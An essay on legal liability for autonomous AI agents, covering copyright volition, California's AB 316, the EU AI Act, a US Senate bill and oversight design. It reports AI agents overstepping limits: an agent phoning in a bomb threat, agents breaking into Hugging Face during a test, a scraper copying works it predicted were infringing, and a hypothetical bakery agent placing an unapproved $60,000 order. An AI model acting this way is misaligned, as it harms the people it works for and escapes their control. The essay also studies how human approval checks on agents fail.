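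That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability and other claims go forward against the maker of a companion chatbot after a 14-year-old user took his own life. The judge did not have to decide whether the chatbot had intended anything, because the claims concerned how the company had designed it. The ruling helps people who suffer physical harm, but it may not help a newspaper whose articles CreatorBot copied, because product liability usually does not cover purely financial losses.

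### Volition and duties for the machine itself

In *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer distinguish what a mental state feels like from what it does. Pain, for example, feels bad and also makes a person pull her hand off a hot stove. A machine could in principle pull away without feeling anything. They argue that copyright law may need only the functional part of volition. If a machine can examine a work and then "choose" whether to copy it, it could count as volitional, which would make its provider directly liable for the copy.

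In *Cablevision*, the court said that an automatic system "engages in no volitional conduct." One thought experiment against this view replaces every computer on the internet with a person whose job is to copy whatever arrives and pass it on. On the court's reasoning, the copying would now be volitional at every stage, although the network would do exactly what it did before. This seems to show that being human is the wrong criterion, because a person who passes on packets without looking has no more say in the copying than the server did.

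CreatorBot, as Mukherjee and Chang describe it, nearly meets the functional test. Its records show that it assessed a source, predicted infringement and proceeded. If that counts as volition, the button test no longer fails when the system starts unasked, because the machine makes the choice that no person made. Netcom's servers would still lack volition, because they relayed every post without examining it.

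A developer could avoid this kind of liability by building a system that never checks whether a work is protected, which creates an incentive not to check. A system that checks and sometimes gets it wrong would expose its developer to more liability than one that copies without checking. A court could reduce this problem by allowing volition to be established by a system's ability to assess works or by a decision to deploy a system that copies without any request.

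The theory also does not fully explain why the provider, not the user, should answer for the machine's choice. The provider built the machine's capacity to choose, which is a good reason to hold the provider responsible if it also runs the machine. But if the user runs the machine on her own computer with her own instructions, the choice looks more like hers.

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors went further in *Law-Following AI* (2025), arguing that the law should place duties directly on AI agents. They do not think this requires giving agents rights. They worry mainly that people could use obedient agents to break the law, so they want agents, especially in government, to be designed to refuse illegal orders.

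Such duties could solve a problem in the CreatorBot case, where secondary claims fail if no person made the copies. If the law forbade the ScraperBots themselves to infringe, their copying would be a wrong, and a publisher could argue that the developer controlled them and profited from the copying. Courts would still have to accept that a company can be vicariously liable for a wrong by something that cannot itself be sued. A legislature could easily say so, but if it is willing to do that, it could instead make the developer directly liable. Giving agents duties is easier to justify as a way to tell developers what to build than as a way to compensate victims.

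### What AB 316 removes and what it leaves

California's legislature chose a much narrower response. AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant in a civil case from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues explain that defendants can still raise every other defense and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, and that the statute does not create strict liability.

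AB 316 bars one defense but leaves the plaintiff to prove the elements of her claim. Suppose the teacher who broke her wrist after the AI agent's bomb threat sues the student for negligence in California. The student may not argue in defense that the agent made the call on its own. But the teacher must still prove that a careful person would not have typed "help me cope with this boring class" into that agent, and that typing it was a proximate cause of her injury. She will lose if she fails to prove either one, even though the student cannot use the barred defense.

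Intent works the same way. To show that the student deliberately caused the panic, the teacher would need evidence that the student wanted it or was nearly certain it would happen. Barring the student from blaming the machine does not show that the student meant to cause the panic. The organization suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion has the same problem.

Defendants can also make a similar argument about foreseeability, which the statute allows. The agent's developer could say that nobody would have expected a request for help in class to lead to a bomb threat. But the threat was unexpected because the agent chose the means itself, so judges will have to decide when such evidence amounts to the forbidden defense. Plausibly, a defendant may use the agent's unpredictability to show what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but may not treat the agent as an independent actor whose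 choice broke the chain of causation.

If courts read it that way, AB 316 would help plaintiffs most with chaining, because it would stop a developer from treating its own system as an intervening cause. CreatorBot's developer could still blame the data broker, which is another company. The law would help less with goal pursuit, where the plaintiff often needs to prove what somebody knew. It would not help the publishers with their copyright claims, because copyright is federal law and a state cannot change the defenses to a federal claim.

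The statute also applies equally to everyone who developed, modified or used the system. The user who asked for a market report loses the same defense as the company that designed the ScraperBots. The statute does not determine how to divide the loss between them, a question Yao notes remains open. Each can still blame the other, and in many cases that will be the main dispute.

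## Designing oversight so that someone answers for what an AI agent does

Suppose a bakery with six shops uses an AI agent to buy its packaging. In March the operations manager told the agent to "make sure we never run out of cake boxes" and gave it her login for the company's trade accounts. One Saturday in June, the agent finds news of a strike at a paper mill. It asks another company's sourcing agent for stock, and that agent finds a supplier the bakery has never used. By evening the bakery's agent has ordered 4,000 cartons of boxes, about two years' supply, for $60,000 without approval from anyone at the bakery.

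The supplier can probably insist on payment. UNCITRAL's model law would treat the order as the bakery's unless the supplier had reason to suspect that the bakery did not expect it, and a large order during a strike is not very suspicious. It is harder to settle who ultimately bears the loss. The bakery, the developer of its agent and the sourcing company will blame one another. A court will have to establish who gave the agent its goal, what authority the agent had, which of its steps someone should have foreseen, and who could have stopped them. Whether it can depends largely on what the companies decided months earlier to record and control.

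### What a court would need to see

| Question | Record or control that answers it | In the bakery's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the goal? | Verified identities for the agent and the people behind it, with a copy of every standing instruction | The manager's sentence from March, and anything the developer added |
| What authority did the agent have? | A written scope: what it may buy, from whom and for how much | Only a login, with no limits |
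| Which steps were foreseeable? | Test results, earlier incidents and warnings in the agent's own records | Whether the agent had over-ordered before |
| How did the task pass between companies? | A log of every message and grant of authority between agents | What the bakery's agent asked for and what the sourcing agent answered |
| Who could have stopped it? | An approval threshold, an alert and a way to suspend the agent | Who heard about the order on Saturday, and whether they could still cancel it |

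An agent's goal may come from more than one person. A developer can set up a shopping agent to favor retailers that share revenue with it, using instructions the customer never sees, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The law professor Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". If the bakery's agent preferred this supplier for that reason, the manager's instruction explains why the agent bought boxes but not why it chose this supplier. A log that starts with the user's first message would omit that reason, so it should include the developer's instructions too. Developers may object that these are trade secrets, but courts often examine trade secrets in confidence.

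The manager's login let the agent do anything she could do. A limit of $5,000 per order would have prevented the purchase if the software enforced it and counted orders together. If the software checked each order separately, the agent could have placed twelve orders of $5,000 without breaking any rule.

It also matters whether the supplier can see the limit. A limit recorded only in the bakery's files may help the bakery in a dispute with the developer, but the supplier could not have known about it. If the supplier's system could read the limit before accepting the order, the bakery could argue much more strongly that the supplier should have known something was wrong.

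Suppose the sourcing agent quoted the quantity in cartons of 50, and the bakery's agent read the figure as single boxes. The bakery wanted 4,000 boxes, about two weeks' supply, and its agent bought 200,000. Each company's own records might look correct, and the mistake would show only in the message between the two agents. The message would also show that a precaution was missing, because a simple price check would have flagged $15 for what the agent took to be one cardboard box.

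Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why such mistakes are hard to prevent. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and customers often don't know the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when different companies' systems interact. Reed and colleagues also warn that a language model can give a plausible explanation of its behavior that need not be true. A log should therefore mainly record messages, permissions and orders. The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping, because a recorded doubt about the quantity could have alerted somebody.

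A stop button is useful only to someone who knows there is something to stop. If the supplier ships on Monday and the bakery gets an alert on Saturday, the manager has a day to cancel. Suspending the bakery's agent might not be enough, because the sourcing agent belongs to another company and could keep using whatever authority it had received. The instruction to stop has to reach the sourcing agent as well.

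### How people use approval

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions. The best data on this come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask permission before acting but let users switch the requests off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users switched off all requests in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

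Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible for a programmer at the screen who can undo a bad edit, but a bakery manager at home on a Saturday isn't watching the agent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the interruption rates are weak evidence of how often users catch something dangerous.

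Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. The company also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

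Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people do. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are routine. The testers were also working on a made-up project and had little to lose, but that was equally true at the start of the session, so it doesn't explain why they did worse later.

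More encouragingly, users in the same data rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Some may have wanted a different approach, but they had evidently read the plan. People seem to pay more attention when approval requests are less frequent and concern something they can judge.

### Approval at thresholds

This is the case for having an agent ask for approval only at thresholds, such as a large sum, a new supplier or a step that nobody can reverse. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need approval about eight times. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were software engineering. Buying things probably involves more steps that are hard to undo.

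The request should also describe what the manager is being asked to approve. The manager learns almost nothing from "Approve order 4417?" The bakery would probably have saved $60,000 if the request had been "Buy 200,000 boxes, about two years' supply, from a company you have never used?" Artzt and deVadoss say in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has "the information, authority, and time necessary" to prevent the harm. They want a higher standard for decisions about matters like jobs, housing and healthcare.

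The main objection is that even a well-designed approval becomes a formality. If the manager gets three sensible requests a week for a year, she may stop reading them. Reed and colleagues also expect people to start rubber-stamping an AI system's suggestions, and say companies must counter this with training and procedures. Training alone seems a weak remedy, given how quickly the testers' attention declined. A company could instead occasionally test its approvers with an order they ought to refuse, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. This would annoy people, but it would give a court some evidence of whether the approvers checked what they approved.

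### Blaming the person who clicked

When approval fails, the approver may get the blame anyway and become a moral crumple zone, as Uber's safety driver did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person who absorbs the blame protects the system and the people who built it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems, but it still wrote that the accident would have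 been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she argues that they acted on bad information, while the designers had left out an indicator and the managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

Suppose the bakery's manager had received a message on her phone reading "Stock found. Restock packaging?" and tapped "yes" while closing a shop. The log would accurately record that she approved the order, but not that she never saw the quantity or the price. A log that records only the click helps turn her into a crumple zone. The log should also include what was on her screen and how long she had to answer.

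But not everyone who is blamed is a crumple zone. If the message had shown 200,000 boxes and $60,000, the manager would have had a real chance to prevent the loss, and it would be fair to hold the bakery responsible for her decision.

### Europe's oversight duties and their new dates

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring these controls. It applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems to record events automatically and to let people oversee them effectively, override their output and interrupt them. Developers must also enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Companies that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training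 and authority. Developers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Six months is short for a legal dispute, since a person may sue several years after a loss. The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for hiring, credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's list, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. That regulation entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The law firm Steptoe gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

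Even then, these rules would not help the bakery, because buying packaging is not on the list. The statute also largely exempts research and testing before a system's release, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore probably fall outside the oversight duties for high-risk systems.

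### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate deals more directly with agents that shop. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would give people a right to use an agent on large online platforms and require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The June discussion draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* includes several of the controls the bakery lacked. A user's authorization of an agent would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent would have to keep real-time records and could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, though it could probably still ask that agent for a recommendation, as the bakery's agent did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify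 standards for credentials that show an agent's scope and for communicating a revocation immediately. A seller could then check an agent's limits before accepting an order.

The draft is weaker on who answers for a mistake. It attributes violations to the agent's provider for enforcement purposes if there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so a single disastrous order might not count. Users can have records deleted, which protects their privacy but could also remove evidence a seller needs. Only platforms with more than 50 million American customers have a duty to admit agents, which leaves out most suppliers of cake boxes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that analyzed the bill as introduced, notes that it does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization.

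The draft would also count a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider. She would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use a platform's special interface. This would cover people who run agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, but registering is a lot to ask of a hobbyist.

### Registering each agent to a person

Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to connect to something, but not who is legally responsible for it. Each system would carry limits on its authority in a form that software could check before each action. Organizations would admit only registered agents, and the responsible person could withdraw an agent's authority.

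The supplier of the boxes could use such a registry to confirm that the bakery stood behind the order and that $60,000 was above its limit. The registry would be less useful against an intrusion, because an agent that has escaped from a test may not present its registration, and criminals have no reason to register. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

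Registration also identifies who should answer for an agent, but it doesn't show that they can pay. A developer could register its agents to a subsidiary with no money. Requiring insurance to register would help, but it would make registration more expensive for small companies and individuals.

### How to make sure the user is the actor

A developer can partly avoid liability through design. The developer of the bakery's agent could move the software from its own servers to the manager's laptop and add a button labeled "Continue?" The developer would still choose the model, write the hidden instructions and decide which suppliers the agent prefers, but the order would now come from the bakery's computer and the manager would make the last click.

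A court that applied the button test would find that she placed the order. In the dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, the Ninth Circuit relied on the network path, and that reasoning would also favor the developer if the case were about who had accessed a website. California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the machine's autonomy but not from blaming the user. Warner's bill might not help either, because Davis Wright Tremaine says it does not deal with agents that work through the user's own browser.

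These designs can also have benefits. Running the software on her own laptop, as with Perplexity's browser, gives the manager more control over it, and a good confirmation message prevents mistakes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a developer can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has. Developers can also deliberately choose how much control the user appears to have. Courts should not penalize local software or confirmation buttons, but they should not treat them as decisive either.

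The incentive can even make products less safe. Suppose an automated check catches more dangerous actions than tired users do, as Anthropic says its own check does. A developer that replaces the approval requests with the check can no longer argue that the user approved everything, so one worried mainly about lawsuits would keep the requests, knowing that hardly anybody reads them.

### Rules that would remove the incentive

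The simplest remedy is to stop assuming that only one party can be the actor. In the Tesla case, McGee told the police that he was driving, and the jury still found Tesla 33% responsible. If the bakery manager and the agent's developer can both be liable, the developer gains much less by making her click. Courts can already hold multiple parties liable in negligence cases, and Judge Newman's approach in *Polyvore* would allow the same in copyright cases.

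Shared liability makes lawsuits longer and more expensive, even for defendants who turn out to owe nothing, and it leaves the user open to liability. Courts should be much more cautious about extending it to an anti-hacking statute that carries prison sentences, because recognizing a second actor means a second party could be convicted of a crime.

Legislators could also require a company that relies on a user's approval as a defense to show that the user had the information, authority and time that Artzt and deVadoss describe. A "Continue?" button with no explanation would then be no defense. Developers would have to design better requests and keep copies of them, and some users would falsely claim that they had not understood. The rule would also need to cover agents that never ask for approval, or developers could avoid it by removing the button.

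*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that liability move from the user to the developer as an agent becomes more autonomous. The proposal is modelled on Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles and describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, where the user closely oversees narrow tasks, the user would remain largely responsible. At the highest, where the agent decides and acts almost alone, the developer and other providers would bear more of the liability. The paper also suggests an insurance scheme that pays victims promptly and recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

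This would reverse the incentive to blame the user, but only if courts judged the level by what the user can see and change. If they counted approval requests instead, a developer could move its product down a level by adding more of them. Developers would probably also raise their prices or refuse risky tasks. Small developers might struggle to find insurance, because insurers have far less experience with AI agents than with cars. There seems to be no good estimate of what this would cost. Users should probably keep some of the liability, since a manager who bears none of it has less reason to set a spending limit.

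None of these rules works if the evidence is missing. A company that expects its logs to be used against it has a reason not to keep them. If the company controlled the missing records and should have kept them, a court could presume that they would have supported the other side. That would be hard on small businesses with poor record-keeping. It would also encourage companies to store more information about their customers, and a household's complete shopping history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Keeping records for a fixed period and limiting access to actual disputes would reduce the privacy risk.

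Under rules like these, the bakery would probably still have to pay the supplier. It would bear part of the loss because it gave an agent an unlimited login, but it could recover some of the money from the developer, whose software never checked the price of a box. If the log showed that the sourcing agent had left out the word "cartons", the sourcing company would owe a share too.
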